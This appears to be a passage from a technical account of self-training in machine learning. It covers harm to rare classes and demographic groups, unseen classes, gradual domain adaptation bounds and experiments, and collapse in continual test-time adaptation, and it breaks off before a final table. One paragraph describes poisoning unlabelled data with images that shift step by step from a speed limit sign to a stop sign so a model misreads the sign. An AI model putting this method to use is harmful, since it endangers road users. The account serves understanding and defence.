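Self-training often harms the classes with the fewest examples, and averages over all classes hide this. Suppose 500 of 10,000 unlabelled messages are spam. The filter catches 300 of them and wrongly marks 50 wanted messages as spam, so 350 of the pseudo-labels are spam, or 3.5% when the true figure is 5%. Because spam looks rarer than it is in the next filter's training data, that filter needs more evidence to label a message as spam and catches less of it.

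A network can also abandon classes that are not rare at all. Training that rewards confident predictions leaves it an easy way out, which is to put nearly everything in a few classes. Arazo and colleagues guard against this with a penalty that grows when the network's average predictions stray from the expected share of each class:

R = Σ p log(p / h̄)

Here p is the expected share of a class and h̄ is the average probability the network gives it. With 500 labels and a strong push towards confident predictions, the error was 60.76% when this penalty had a weight of 0.1 and 14.72% when the weight was 0.8. The stronger penalty recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it needs the true class shares. Arazo and colleagues assumed equal shares, which is correct for CIFAR-10 but not for the house-number data on which FlexMatch did poorly.

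In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) tested how having fewer labels for some classes affects MixMatch, a method that combines pseudo-labels with mixup. They trained it on CIFAR-10. With 25 labels for every class, accuracy on dogs stayed low throughout training. When they cut the labels to 12 for five of the classes, including dogs, accuracy on dogs fell during training, while accuracy on cars, which kept their 25 labels, rose. The smaller set also had fewer labels in total (185 against 250), so the imbalance may not explain the whole difference.

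### Groups that gain less than others

Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern when every class had the same number of examples. They measured it with a benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (accuracy after self-training − accuracy from labels alone) / (accuracy with every label known − accuracy from labels alone)

The ratio divides a group's gain in accuracy from self-training by the gain that full labels would give. A group that goes from 60% to 84%, when full labels would give 90%, has a ratio of 0.8. A group that falls from 40% to 38%, when full labels would give 80%, has a ratio of −0.05. On image and text tasks, the classes that the starting model already handled well tended to have higher ratios. In one test, researchers trained a model on 20 broad classes of photograph and then checked it on the 100 narrower classes inside them. Some of the narrower classes had negative ratios, which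 would not have shown up in the accuracy on the broad classes.

Their analysis attributes most of the problem to the starting model. Extra examples help a group if their labels are right, and wrong labels reduce the gain. In their approximation, the group gets a fraction 1 − η/Δ of the possible gain, where η is the share of wrong labels in the group's training data and Δ is the gain that correctly labelled examples would have brought. If Δ is 0.20, a group with 10% wrong labels gets half of the possible gain. A group with 30% wrong labels does worse than before, losing half as much as it could have gained.

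The effect matters most when the groups are people. Zhu and colleagues trained models to detect toxic online comments and compared eight groups, made up of toxic and non-toxic comments mentioning Asian, Black, Latino or white people. With 400 labelled comments drawn from the uneven raw data, the ratios ranged from −14% for non-toxic comments mentioning Latino people to 29% for non-toxic comments mentioning white people. Three groups lost accuracy.

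| Training data | Spread of the ratios (standard deviation, in points) | Groups that lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 labels, unbalanced | 19.28 | 3 |
| 400 labels, labelled data balanced | 17.29 | 2 |
| 400 labels, all data balanced | 15.29 | 1 |
| 800 labels, all data balanced | 7.64 | 0 |

Balancing means drawing comments from smaller groups more often, so that each group has equal weight in training. Balancing alone cut the spread by about a fifth, and doubling the labels as well brought the total cut to 60%. Balancing the unlabelled comments also requires knowing each comment's group, which a developer may not know. Even with 800 labels, the eight groups averaged only 15% of the improvement that full labels would have brought, and Zhu and colleagues describe these tests as preliminary.

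### Classes the model has never seen

Unlabelled collections often contain things that none of the human labels cover. A classifier trained on five kinds of object, none of them trucks, still has to assign a truck to one of the five. If it labels the truck a car with a confidence of 0.96, the truck becomes a training example for cars.

Researchers had long held that unlabelled images of unknown classes do harm, but many of their tests kept the unlabelled collection at a fixed size, so each such image displaced one of a known class. In *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the loss of useful images could explain the drop in accuracy. They kept the unlabelled images of known classes fixed and added images of unknown classes. The CIFAR-10 test had five known classes, with 100 labels in total,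 and five unknown classes. The CIFAR-100 test used 1,000 labels. The table gives accuracy on the known classes with none and with all of the unknown-class images added, averaged over three runs. The last three methods were designed to cope with unknown classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, none | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-100, none | CIFAR-100, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61.7% | 61.7% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
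| Plain pseudo-labelling | 67.7% | 65.4% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 36.5% | 44.1% | 17.6% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 63.8% | 44.3% | 31.7% |
| SoftMatch | 76.4% | 60.7% | 45.5% | 40.8% |
| UASD | 61.8% | 61.8% | 41.5% | 41.1% |
| MTCF | 77.2% | 69.2% | 24.8% | 22.2% |
| OpenMatch | 71.3% | 47.3% | 36.7% | 29.2% |

He and colleagues conclude that unknown classes do not necessarily hurt and can sometimes help. Their results support this in particular cases. When they added a smaller number of images from a single unknown class, FixMatch scored 71.0% with trucks, well above its score with no unknown images, and 50.4% with frogs. Still, most of the methods lost accuracy as more unknown images were added, even with the known images held fixed, so the old worry that unknown classes do harm was largely right. The size of FixMatch's fall is less certain. With no unknown images, it did no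 better than training on the labels alone and scored far below what Sohn and colleagues got from a similar number of labels per class, which suggests that the set-up did not suit it.

The usual remedy is to detect the unknown images and remove them or give them less weight, but it helped little here. OpenMatch adds a separate detector for each known class to FixMatch. On CIFAR-10 it lost 24.0 points, compared with 24.7 for FixMatch, though OpenMatch started higher. UASD lost nothing, but it did no better than training on the labeled images alone. MTCF learns to filter out unknown images while it learns the classes. It stayed 7.5 points above the labels-only baseline on CIFAR-10, but fell far below that baseline on CIFAR-100 even when there were no unknown images to filter.

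Anyone who can add to the unlabelled data could also mislead a model on purpose, without changing any labels. An attacker who wants a certain stop sign read as a speed limit sign could add a series of images that change in small steps from an ordinary speed limit sign to that stop sign. The model labels the first few correctly, trains on them, and extends the same label to the next images in each round. A confidence threshold offers little protection, because each image closely resembles one the model already labels with high confidence.

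## Can self-training follow data that change gradually?

Even a model with a very low starting loss can fail when the distribution shifts. But many shifts are gradual. Sensors age slowly, and the signals a brain implant records change over a day. Kumar and colleagues asked whether a model can follow such a shift by training on unlabelled data collected along the way. Their procedure, gradual self-training, needs a source model and an ordered series of unlabelled datasets, each slightly further from the original data than the last. The goal is for the model to classify the final dataset, called the target, well.

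1. Label every input in the next dataset with the current model, using hard labels.
2. Discard the 10% of inputs on which the model is least confident.
3. Train the model on the rest, with regularisation.
4. Repeat these steps on each later dataset, ending with the target.

Each round trains only on the newest dataset. Self-training uses the human-labelled examples just to train the source model, so later rounds cannot use them to correct mistakes.

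### Two classes on the move

Suppose every message has two scores. In the first dataset, all spam is at (1, 1) and all wanted mail is at (−1, −1). The source model happens to use only the second score and calls a message spam when that score is above zero, which is right every time. The second score then drifts. In the next dataset, spam is at (1, 1/3) and wanted mail is at (−1, −1/3), so the source model is still right about every message. In the last dataset, spam is at (1, −1/3) and wanted mail is at (−1, 1/3), so it is wrong about every message.

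Self-training directly on the last dataset cannot fix this, because every pseudo-label is reversed. The student can reach zero training loss on these labels and still have 0% accuracy.

The source model labels the middle dataset correctly, but that dataset's inputs lie only 1/3 from the old boundary. If regularisation makes the student keep every input at least 1 from its own boundary, the student has to rely mainly on the first score, which has not drifted, so it also labels the last dataset correctly. Kumar and colleagues use a similar example to show that direct adaptation can fail completely where gradual adaptation succeeds.

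### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

The theorem covers two-class linear classifiers trained with the ramp loss, the capped loss described in the previous section. It has four main assumptions.

- The length of the classifier's weights is at most R. To reach zero loss, a classifier must then keep inputs at least 1/R from its boundary, and this distance is the margin.
- From one dataset to the next, the inputs of each class move by at most ρ, and ρ is smaller than the margin.
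- Each class keeps the same share of the data.
- For every dataset, some classifier of this type has a loss of at most α*. It can be a different classifier each time.

The product ρR is the movement as a fraction of the margin. If a model has loss L on the old dataset, then after one round of self-training on n inputs from the new one, its loss there is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

2/(1 − ρR) · L + α* + (4BR + √(2 log(2/δ)))/√n

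where B measures the typical size of the inputs. The last term comes from having a limited sample and disappears with unlimited data.

The factor 2/(1 − ρR) comes from counting wrong labels. Take ρR = 0.2 and a starting loss of 0.1%.

1. A model gives each input a score, and an input whose score is on the correct side by more than 0.2 cannot cross the boundary in one step. Every other input already has a ramp loss of at least 0.8. Since the average loss is 0.1%, those inputs make up at most 0.1%/0.8 = 0.125% of the data, so at most 0.125% of the pseudo-labels are wrong.
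2. Some classifier has a loss of α* on the true labels of the new dataset. Against the pseudo-labels, its loss is at most α* + 0.125%. The student minimises the loss on the pseudo-labels, so it does at least as well.
3. Switching back from pseudo-labels to true labels can add another 0.125%, because each wrong label may hide a full loss.

The total is α* + 0.25%, and 0.25% is 2.5 times the starting loss. Half of that factor comes from training on wrong labels, and the other half from the loss those labels hide.

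Over T steps the factor compounds. Writing β for 2/(1 − ρR), and assuming that the source model's loss α₀ is at least α*, the bound with unlimited data is

loss on the target ≤ β^(T+1) · α₀

In the example, β = 2.5, so the bound is 0.6% after one step, 3.9% after three, 24% after five and 61% after six. After seven steps it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound is partly loose because it includes an extra factor of β to cover α*. If a perfect classifier exists for every dataset, that factor isn't needed, and the bound falls to 9.8% after five steps and 24% after six. If the source model also has zero loss, the loss stays at zero for any number of steps.

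Limited data weaken the guarantee much sooner. With 2,000 inputs per step, 95% certainty and BR = 1 (inputs are typically only one margin from the origin), the sampling term alone is 15%, and every later step multiplies it by β. The theorem helps explain when gradual self-training can work, but it gives no useful error estimate for a real system.

### Can errors really multiply?

Kumar and colleagues also constructed a series of datasets on which the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited data. The version here uses the same mechanism but different positions, because with the positions in their paper the student could lower its loss by moving its boundary and would correct itself.

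Suppose inputs lie on a line, the margin is 1, and the boundary starts at 0. Half of all inputs are negative and sit at −10. Another 49% are positive and sit at 1. The remaining 1% are also positive but sit at −0.49, so the teacher labels them negative. In the next dataset, 0.9% of all inputs move from 1 to 0.5. The teacher still labels them correctly, but they are now within the margin. The student could restore their margin by moving the boundary left to −0.5, but it would then contradict the pseudo-labels of the 1% at −0.49. The loss is 1% if the boundary moves and 0.51 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.9% = 0.96% if it stays, so the student leaves it at 0. One dataset later, the 0.9% have moved to −0.49, and the model misclassifies 1.9% of inputs.

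The existing errors outweigh the inputs that are about to become errors. As errors accumulate, a larger group can cross next without moving the boundary. The loss nearly doubles every two datasets, rising from 1% to about 25% after ten. A boundary at −5 would have made no errors on any of these datasets.

This growth is still far slower than the theorem allows. In this example, inputs move by up to 0.99 of the margin, so β is 200 and the bound is useless after one step. The example shows that the loss can grow exponentially, but not that it can grow as fast as β^T.

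Errors do not build up when the data have a more favourable shape. Kumar and colleagues studied two classes that form round bell curves of equal width, centred on opposite sides of the origin. The centres must stay at least a distance B from the origin (in the earlier formula, B was the input size) and move by at most B/4 per step. If the source model's boundary starts within about 14 degrees of the best one, then with unlimited data the method finds exactly the best boundary for every dataset. Near the old boundary, only the best boundary has the lowest loss on unlabelled data, so small errors from the previous step disappear. The proof assumes that each round finds this lowest point without straying far from the previous weights, and the paper leaves open whether ordinary training does so.

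The choice of loss also matters in theory. The hinge loss resembles the ramp loss but has no upper limit, so a few extreme inputs can have as much influence as all the others combined. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a model trained with the hinge loss starts with a low loss but gets every input wrong two datasets later. They add that the hinge loss usually works better in practice because it is easier to minimise.

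### The experiments

Most of the experiments used small neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. Kumar and colleagues tested three shifts.

- **Portraits** contains photographs from American high school yearbooks, and the task is to tell whether a pupil is male or female. The source data were the first 2,000 photographs, from 1905 to 1935. The next 14,000, up to 1969, were unlabelled and formed seven steps, and the target was the 2,000 after that, up to 1973.
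- **Rotating MNIST** uses handwritten digits. The source digits were turned by 0 to 5 degrees, 42,000 unlabelled ones by gradually larger angles, and the target digits by 55 to 60 degrees. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the model could not follow an individual digit as it turned.
- **Gaussian** data were artificial, with two bell-shaped classes in 100 dimensions whose centres and shapes changed over ten steps of 500 inputs. This was the one task with a linear classifier.

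The table gives accuracy on the target, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Gaussian | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, unadapted | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training directly on the target | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data pooled | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The pooled method used the same unlabelled data and number of rounds as gradual self-training but ignored the order of the data, so the difference between the last two rows is the effect of the order. It was 50 points on the rotating digits but only 5 on the Portraits photographs, the one real dataset of the three. Training every method for 50% longer on Portraits raised direct self-training to 80.7%, while gradual self-training stayed at 83.9%.

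Kumar and colleagues found that regularisation and hard labels both mattered, as the theory of copying teachers predicts. Their tests began with a source model trained without regularisation. On the rotating digits, gradual self-training reached 83.8% accuracy with both, 45.8% without regularisation and 44.1% with soft labels. On Portraits, the figures were 82.6%, 76.5% and 80.1%. In ordinary supervised learning, regularisation matters less as the data grow, but here it remained important. When the same digits turned by three degrees at a time, regularised training reached 93.1% with 2,000 images and 87.4% with 20,000, while unregularised training stayed at about 55%.

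One control experiment kept the same source and target digits but replaced the gradually turning digits in between with a changing mixture of upright and fully turned ones. The first of the 20 datasets contained 5% turned digits, the second 10%, and so on. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as direct self-training on the target (33.0%). By most measures each dataset was close to the next, since only 5% of the images differed in kind. But those images had jumped by about 55 degrees, with no intermediate images to link them to the digits the model could already classify. A gradual change in the mix therefore does not help if the new inputs are unlike anything before them, as when a camera maker gradually replaces one lens with another across a fleet of cars.

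### A bound that adds instead of multiplying

The exponential bound suggests using as few intermediate datasets as possible, but in practice a moderately large number works better. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, addressed this mismatch. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

loss on the target ≤ α₀ + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

Δ is the average distance between neighbouring datasets. In its simplest form, this distance is how far an input moves on average, with a change of label also counted as movement. TΔ is the total length of the path from source to target. The analysis allows class proportions to change, though such changes add to the distance, and it works with many loss functions.

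This is consistent with the example in which errors nearly double. Kumar and colleagues measure how far inputs may move, regardless of how many do. In that example, the share of inputs that moved grew from 0.9% to almost 12%, so Δ grew along with the errors.

The additive bound is less useful for showing that adaptation helps. Its proof begins with a lemma that uses the distance between two distributions to bound how much any fixed classifier's loss can differ between them. Applying this lemma directly to the source and target gives the unadapted source model a bound of α₀ plus a constant times TΔ, without the sampling terms. The guarantee for gradual self-training is therefore no better than the one for leaving the model alone. In the two-score example, the inputs shift so far that both bounds allow every prediction to be wrong. The theorem by Kumar and colleagues is weaker over many steps,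 but it explains why gradual self-training succeeds in this example.

The additive bound does suggest a best number of steps. Each step adds a sampling error of about 1/√n, while more steps also mean more unlabelled data in total, which lowers the last term. If L is the distance from source to target and Δmax the largest average step allowed, the best number is

T* = max{ L/Δmax , (1 + Δmax√n)^(−2/3) }

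up to constants and logarithms in the second expression. The first expression is the smallest number of steps that can cover the distance. The second is below 1 unless the hidden constants are large, so the formula cannot give a designer an actual number. It does imply that when the average gap between datasets is large, fewer steps are better.

Wang, Li and Zhao tested the prediction on four tasks with 20 runs per setting. They used rotating digits, digits whose pixel values gradually rise, a longer version of Portraits that runs to 2013, and a table of forest measurements sorted by distance from water. On all four tasks, the error on the target first fell and then rose as they added intermediate datasets.

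They also conclude that the intermediate data should lie as close as possible to the shortest path between source and target. Designers who must make their own intermediate data now use this as a guide.

### Giving the model a smoother path

Recent methods change how the model moves from one dataset to the next, or supply datasets that are missing. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, introduced STDW, which trains on two neighbouring datasets at once. The loss is

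(1 − w) · (loss on the older dataset) + w · (loss on the newer one)

and the weight w rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps before the model moves on. The model also relabels the data batch by batch as it improves, instead of labelling a whole dataset in advance. With no intermediate data on Portraits, a rising weight gave 85.3% accuracy and a constant weight of one half gave 84.7%, a small difference.

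Real intermediate data helped much more on the rotating digits than on Portraits. With only source and target data, STDW without extra weighting steps reached 81.5% accuracy on the digits, and adding one real dataset between them raised this to 95.9%. On Portraits, the same addition raised accuracy from 83.7% to 84.1%.

Another approach is to select pseudo-labels more strictly. Kumar and colleagues discarded the least confident 10%, and without that step the accuracy of gradual self-training fell from 87.9% to 80.3% on the rotating digits and from 83.8% to 81.7% on Portraits. In *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues (2026) provide a theory for such rules. Their bound has one term for rejected inputs and another for errors among the accepted labels, the same trade-off between quantity and quality as in FixMatch's threshold. Keeping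 a fixed percentage of the most confident inputs directly sets the share rejected, which a confidence threshold does not do. Under what they call mild conditions, both terms grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 10 rounds to 20 adds about as much as going from 20 to 40. These conditions concern how confidence relates to correctness, and a designer without new labels cannot easily check them after a shift.

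### When the intermediate data are missing

Sometimes the intermediate data exist but nobody has recorded their order. *Gradual Domain Adaptation without Indexed Intermediate Domains* describes IDOL, a method that trains models to tell datasets apart, uses those models to roughly order the unlabelled inputs, and then refines that order.

The order of the intermediate datasets matters a great deal. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, trained their method, FlowGDA, on the same datasets in different orders. On Portraits it reached 87.6% in the right order, 85.4% when neighbouring datasets swapped places, 81.7% in random order and 79.8% in reverse. It reached 80.9% with no intermediate data, so using the datasets in reverse order was worse than leaving them out. The same was true of the other three tasks.

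In other cases a designer has only the source and target data and must generate the data between them. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Gradient Flow* reviews earlier ways of doing this. Sagawa and Hino trained a generative model that gradually turns the source distribution into the target distribution. GIFT and GOAT use optimal transport to pair source inputs with target inputs so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible, then place new points on the line between each pair. For example, if a source input with features (0, 2) is paired with a target input at (4, 0), the points in between are (1, 1.5), (2, 1) and (3, 0.5). Zeng et al. (2026), in *Pave Your Own Path*, extend the idea to graphs, such as networks of linked documents, and report accuracy gains of up to 6.8% over the best existing methods for adapting to new graphs.

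The pairing can go wrong because the target has no labels. Suppose spam makes up half of the source messages and 80% of the target messages. At least 30% of the pairs must then match a wanted source message with a spam target message, and training on the points between them teaches the model to label spam as wanted mail. *Rethinking the Flow-based Gradual Domain Adaptation* identifies a different weakness in many methods, which first estimate the full probability distribution of the target data. An inaccurate estimate can mislead the model at every later step.

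FlowGDA learns a path through features, the internal numbers that a network computes from each input. For each pair of neighbouring datasets, a second network learns the direction and speed at which features should move from one to the other. A third network moves the features of the human-labelled examples towards the current dataset, and training penalises the model if the original classifier no longer classifies them correctly. FlowGDA assigns no pseudo-labels, so it is more an alternative to self-training than a version of it. Its advantage is that it uses the human labels throughout.

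The table gives the accuracies that Wang, Cao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues report on the four standard tasks.

| Method | Portraits | Forest cover | Brightened digits | Rotating digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training | 82.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| IDOL | 85.5% | 72.1% | 78.3% | 87.5% |
| Sagawa and Hino | 84.6% | 70.8% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| GOAT | 83.6% | 69.9% | 91.8% | 86.4% |
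| STDW | 87.1% | 74.2% | 98.3% | 97.6% |
| FlowGDA | 87.6% | 76.1% | 99.2% | 97.0% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The baseline figures of 83.8% and 82.6% match those that Kumar and colleagues published for digits turned by 55 to 60 degrees and for a source model without regularisation. STDW was tested on digits turned by only 45 degrees. Its detailed results for Portraits also peak at 86.1%, a point below the figure in the main comparison. Huang and colleagues left STDW out of their comparison, although several of them had helped to develop it.

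The pattern across columns is more reliable. The newest methods nearly solve the digit tasks, where the researchers created the shift themselves and know that it is smooth. They beat plain gradual self-training by about five points on photographs and by one to three on forest cover. IDOL, GOAT and the method of Sagawa and Hino all do worse than plain gradual self-training on forest cover, so generated or reordered data cannot safely replace real intermediate data.

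### Which assumptions real data break

The assumption that class proportions stay constant is the easiest to test, and the Portraits data violate it. Kumar and colleagues point out that the share of female pupils in the photographs changes over the decades. A change in proportions can raise the error even if the inputs within each class stay the same. Suppose a filter misses one spam message in ten and never misclassifies wanted mail. If spam rises from 5% of messages to 50%, the filter's error rises tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%, whereas the theorem with ρR = 0.2 allowed a factor of 2.5. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, cites the theorem in support of self-training on real drift, although the share of malware among new programs need not stay constant.

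The limit on movement is harder to check. It applies to every input, so one outlier that moves further than the margin breaks it. Wang, Li and Zhao note that two datasets can look alike and still be infinitely far apart by this measure. Nobody can observe the movement directly, because the photographs from 1950 and 1951 show different people. A designer can measure the distance between two unlabelled collections, but the theorem's limit applies to the distance within each class.

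Unlabelled data also cannot show whether two classes have changed places. Suppose the scores of spam and wanted mail drift towards each other until they overlap, and then separate again. The unlabelled scores look the same whether the two groups crossed or turned back, so someone has to label a few new messages to find out. The result for bell curves excludes this case by assuming that the centres stay apart. The general theorem excludes it by assuming that a good classifier exists at every step and that each movement is smaller than the margin.

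Gradual self-training also becomes less accurate as the data move further from the labeled examples. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Portraits experiment with 20,000 intermediate photographs instead of 14,000 and took the next 2,000 as the target. Gradual self-training reached 60.6% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for direct self-training and 57.4% for pooling. That was 23 points lower than in the first experiment, whose target photographs were only a few years older, and not far above guessing on a task with two classes. When data never stop changing, the number of steps has no limit, and neither general bound guarantees anything in the long run.

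## Why does a model that never stops adapting collapse, and what prevents it?

Gradual self-training runs through a fixed series of datasets and then stops. A driving system or a security camera keeps receiving images for as long as it operates, and often nobody can say where one kind of weather ends and the next begins. Continual test-time adaptation is self-training under these conditions. As Maharana and colleagues define it, the model starts from its source weights and receives small batches of unlabelled inputs. It has no access to its original training data and gets no signal when the distribution shifts. It usually makes one update per batch, and each update starts from the weights that the last one left:

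θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(xₜ; θₜ)

Here xₜ is the current batch, L is a loss that needs no labels, and the learning rate α sets the size of each update. The definition also excludes resetting the model to its source weights, although several of the safeguards described below do this.

### What Tent changes after each batch

Most later methods build on Tent (2021), which minimises the average entropy of the model's predictions and changes only the network's batch normalisation layers. These layers subtract each internal feature's mean, divide by its standard deviation, multiply by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Normally, the mean and standard deviation come from the training images. Tent handles each batch, typically 64 images, as follows.

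1. Recompute every feature's mean and standard deviation from the batch itself.
2. Predict the class probabilities for each image. These predictions are the model's answers for the batch.
3. Compute the average entropy of the predictions.
4. Take one step that lowers this entropy, changing only the scales and shifts.
5. Keep the new scales and shifts for the next batch.

Step 1 alone helps considerably. Suppose a feature had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on the training images, and fog reduces these to 3 and 0.5. A value of 3.5 is high for a foggy image, but normalizing it with the training statistics gives −0.75, which looks low. Normalizing it with the batch's own statistics gives +1. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reports that step 1 alone raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 18.0% to 31.5% on a stream of damaged ImageNet photographs.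 Step 1 doesn't change the learned weights, so mistakes cannot build up from one batch to the next. They can build up in steps 3 to 5, which turn Tent into a form of self-training.

### Why the early gain reverses

Tent usually helps at first. In *The Entropy Enigma* (2024), Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues ran it for up to 50,000 updates on three collections of damaged images. Accuracy rose and then fell, and the number of updates before the peak varied with the data.

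The rise in accuracy cannot depend mainly on the model repeating its correct answers. The usual explanation is that confident predictions tend to be right, so more confidence should mean more accuracy. To test this, the researchers took photographs with added noise and removed every one that the source model classified correctly, about 45% of them. When Tent adapted only to the remaining images, which the model had got wrong, accuracy on held-out images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when Tent used all the images.

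They next looked at the features that the network computes for each image just before it chooses a class. They measured how tightly the images formed groups and how far those groups lay from the average features of each class in clean ImageNet images. The groups became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy rose and while it fell. The groups stayed near the clean class averages while accuracy rose but drifted away as it fell, and the further they drifted, the more accuracy the model lost (a correlation of −0.79).

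This is why the loss can fall even as the model fails. Entropy falls when groups of image features tighten, wherever those groups are. Tent leaves the network's final layer unchanged, so it still assigns classes according to where the features of the training images lay. If a tight group has drifted into another class's region, its images get confident but wrong labels.

Press and colleagues reproduced the same reversal in a model small enough to analyse, with two classes, two input features, one normalisation layer and a linear classifier. The corruption adds noise mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. With moderate noise (a variance of 4), entropy minimisation found an accurate direction and stayed there. With strong noise (a variance of 25), it found the accurate direction, then moved away from it and ended up relying on the noise. This happens because low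 entropy only requires scores far from zero. If the useful feature is always +1 or −1, giving it a weight of 1 produces a confidence of 0.73. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, giving it the same weight typically produces a confidence of about 0.97, although the noise contains no information about the class.

### Fewer and fewer classes

As adaptation continues, the model uses fewer of its classes. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, measured this with an effective number of classes, the exponential of the entropy of the model's average prediction over a recent window. A model that spreads its predictions evenly over 50 of 1,000 classes scores 50. On streams of damaged ImageNet images, error tended to rise as this number fell. The number fell slowly when all classes were equally common, but it fell sharply,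 and the model collapsed, when a changing set of classes dominated the stream and the learning rate was high. A low number can also be correct, since a stream may contain only a few classes.

A majority class can absorb the others because a single update to shared weights changes many predictions at once. Suppose a spam filter scores 80 messages at −0.6 (probably wanted mail) and 20 at +0.6 (probably spam), and an update can only add the same amount to every score. Lowering the scores makes the predictions for the 80 more confident, and raising them does the same for the 20. Each message initially has an equal effect on the update, so the 80 outweigh the 20 and all the scores fall. Once the scores have fallen by more than 0.6, the 20 spam messages also have negative scores, and every message then contributes to lowering the scores further. With 50 messages on each side, the effects would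 cancel.

Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation*, proved that in this model every prediction ends up in the majority class at any learning rate, provided the starting scores are within about 0.77 of zero. They studied outlining objects in images, where each pixel takes the place of a message. They also proved a weaker version for networks in which an update changes the pixels' scores by different amounts. On pictures of skin lesions, the unadapted model scored 0.486 for overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adapting its text prompts by entropy minimisation lowered the score to 0.006. Adapting its normalisation layers lowered the score to 0.427, but improved results on photographs with less uneven outlines. Wang and colleagues reset the model after each image, so the majority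 effect can do damage even without a long stream.

### How one class absorbs its neighbours

Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analysed the last stage with a simple classifier that keeps a running estimate of each class's centre. The inputs in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for the negative class and 2 for the positive class. The classifier labels each batch of inputs, then moves each estimated centre 5% of the way towards the average of the inputs it gave that label. The researchers flipped 10% of the correct positive labels to negative to imitate a difficult stream.

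Let ε be the share of inputs labelled negative that are really positive. If ε stays at 0.2, the negative centre settles near 0.4, because it averages 80% of inputs centred on 0 and 20% centred on 2. But a negative centre at 0.4 also moves the boundary between the classes, so the classifier labels more positive inputs as negative and ε grows. Hoang and colleagues proved that the centre keeps moving towards the other class as long as

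ε > 1 − d/D

where D is the distance between the true centres and d is the distance that the negative centre still has to travel. The threshold is 0 at the start, 0.2 when the centre reaches 0.4, and 0.5 when it reaches 1. By then a single wide curve covers all the data and every input gets the negative label. Collapse therefore needs an error share that keeps growing, and a short burst of errors is not enough.

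According to the theorem, the risk depends on the class proportions, the distance between the classes, the update rate and the error share. Because the researchers flipped the labels themselves, the analysis covers how errors grow but not where the first ones come from. The expected pattern also appeared in a real network when they ran RoTTA, a method with an averaged teacher, on CIFAR-10-C, a set of damaged CIFAR-10 photographs. After 20 passes through the data, it labelled almost every animal a deer and the vehicles airplanes. Classes with similar features in the source model were the most likely to merge.

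Press and colleagues consider a model collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model left unadapted, which is the definition used in the rest of this account. Hoang and colleagues consider it collapsed when some classes still occur in the data but their share of the predictions has fallen to zero, and they consider this irreversible without a reset. A model can meet the second definition and still be more accurate than the unadapted model. If it never predicts 50 of 1,000 equally common classes, it loses at most five points of accuracy on those classes, and it may have gained twenty on the others.

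Real-world data streams often repeat, as when a camera sees day and night in turn. Hoang and colleagues imitated this by testing a model on the same 15 kinds of image damage 20 times over, with a few classes dominating each batch. The table gives accuracy on damaged ImageNet images (ImageNet-C). TRIBE adds a fixed copy of the source model to the usual teacher and student, and PeTTA is the researchers' own method.

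| Method | 1st visit | 2nd visit | 10th visit | 20th visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| EATA | 39.6% | 40.7% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| RoTTA | 31.7% | 37.9% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| TRIBE | 36.4% | 36.0% | 20.2% | 0.1% |
| PeTTA | 34.7% | 38.3% | 40.0% | 39.8% |

In a test with only one visit, EATA would have ranked first and PeTTA third. Of the three methods that failed, TRIBE lasted longest, but it lost almost all its accuracy between the tenth and thirteenth visits.

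### A benchmark long enough to show collapse

Until 2023, the standard test for continual adaptation on ImageNet was a stream of 750,000 images that went through 15 kinds of damage, switching abruptly from one to the next. Press and colleagues found this too short and too uneven in difficulty to separate stable methods from ones that slowly fail. Their replacement, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), has runs of 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 updates with batches of 64.

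Each CCC image carries two kinds of damage, such as motion blur and noise. Over time the severity of one falls in small steps while the other rises, so blur gradually gives way to noise, and noise to something else. To keep the difficulty constant, each run follows a path along which the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 stays near 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). Finding these paths took 463 million test images, because the model had to be tested on each combination of damage and severity. Each difficulty level has three speeds of change and three orders of damage, which makes 27 runs in all. The images come from 50,000 ImageNet photographs, cropped and flipped at random, so each photograph appears about 150 times per run in different forms.

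The table gives the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 on the older stream and on CCC. CoTTA uses an averaged teacher and randomly restores source weights. EATA filters its inputs and penalises movement away from the source weights, and ETA is EATA without that penalty. RDumb, which Press and colleagues proposed as a deliberately simple baseline, runs ETA and resets the model to its source weights every 1,000 updates.

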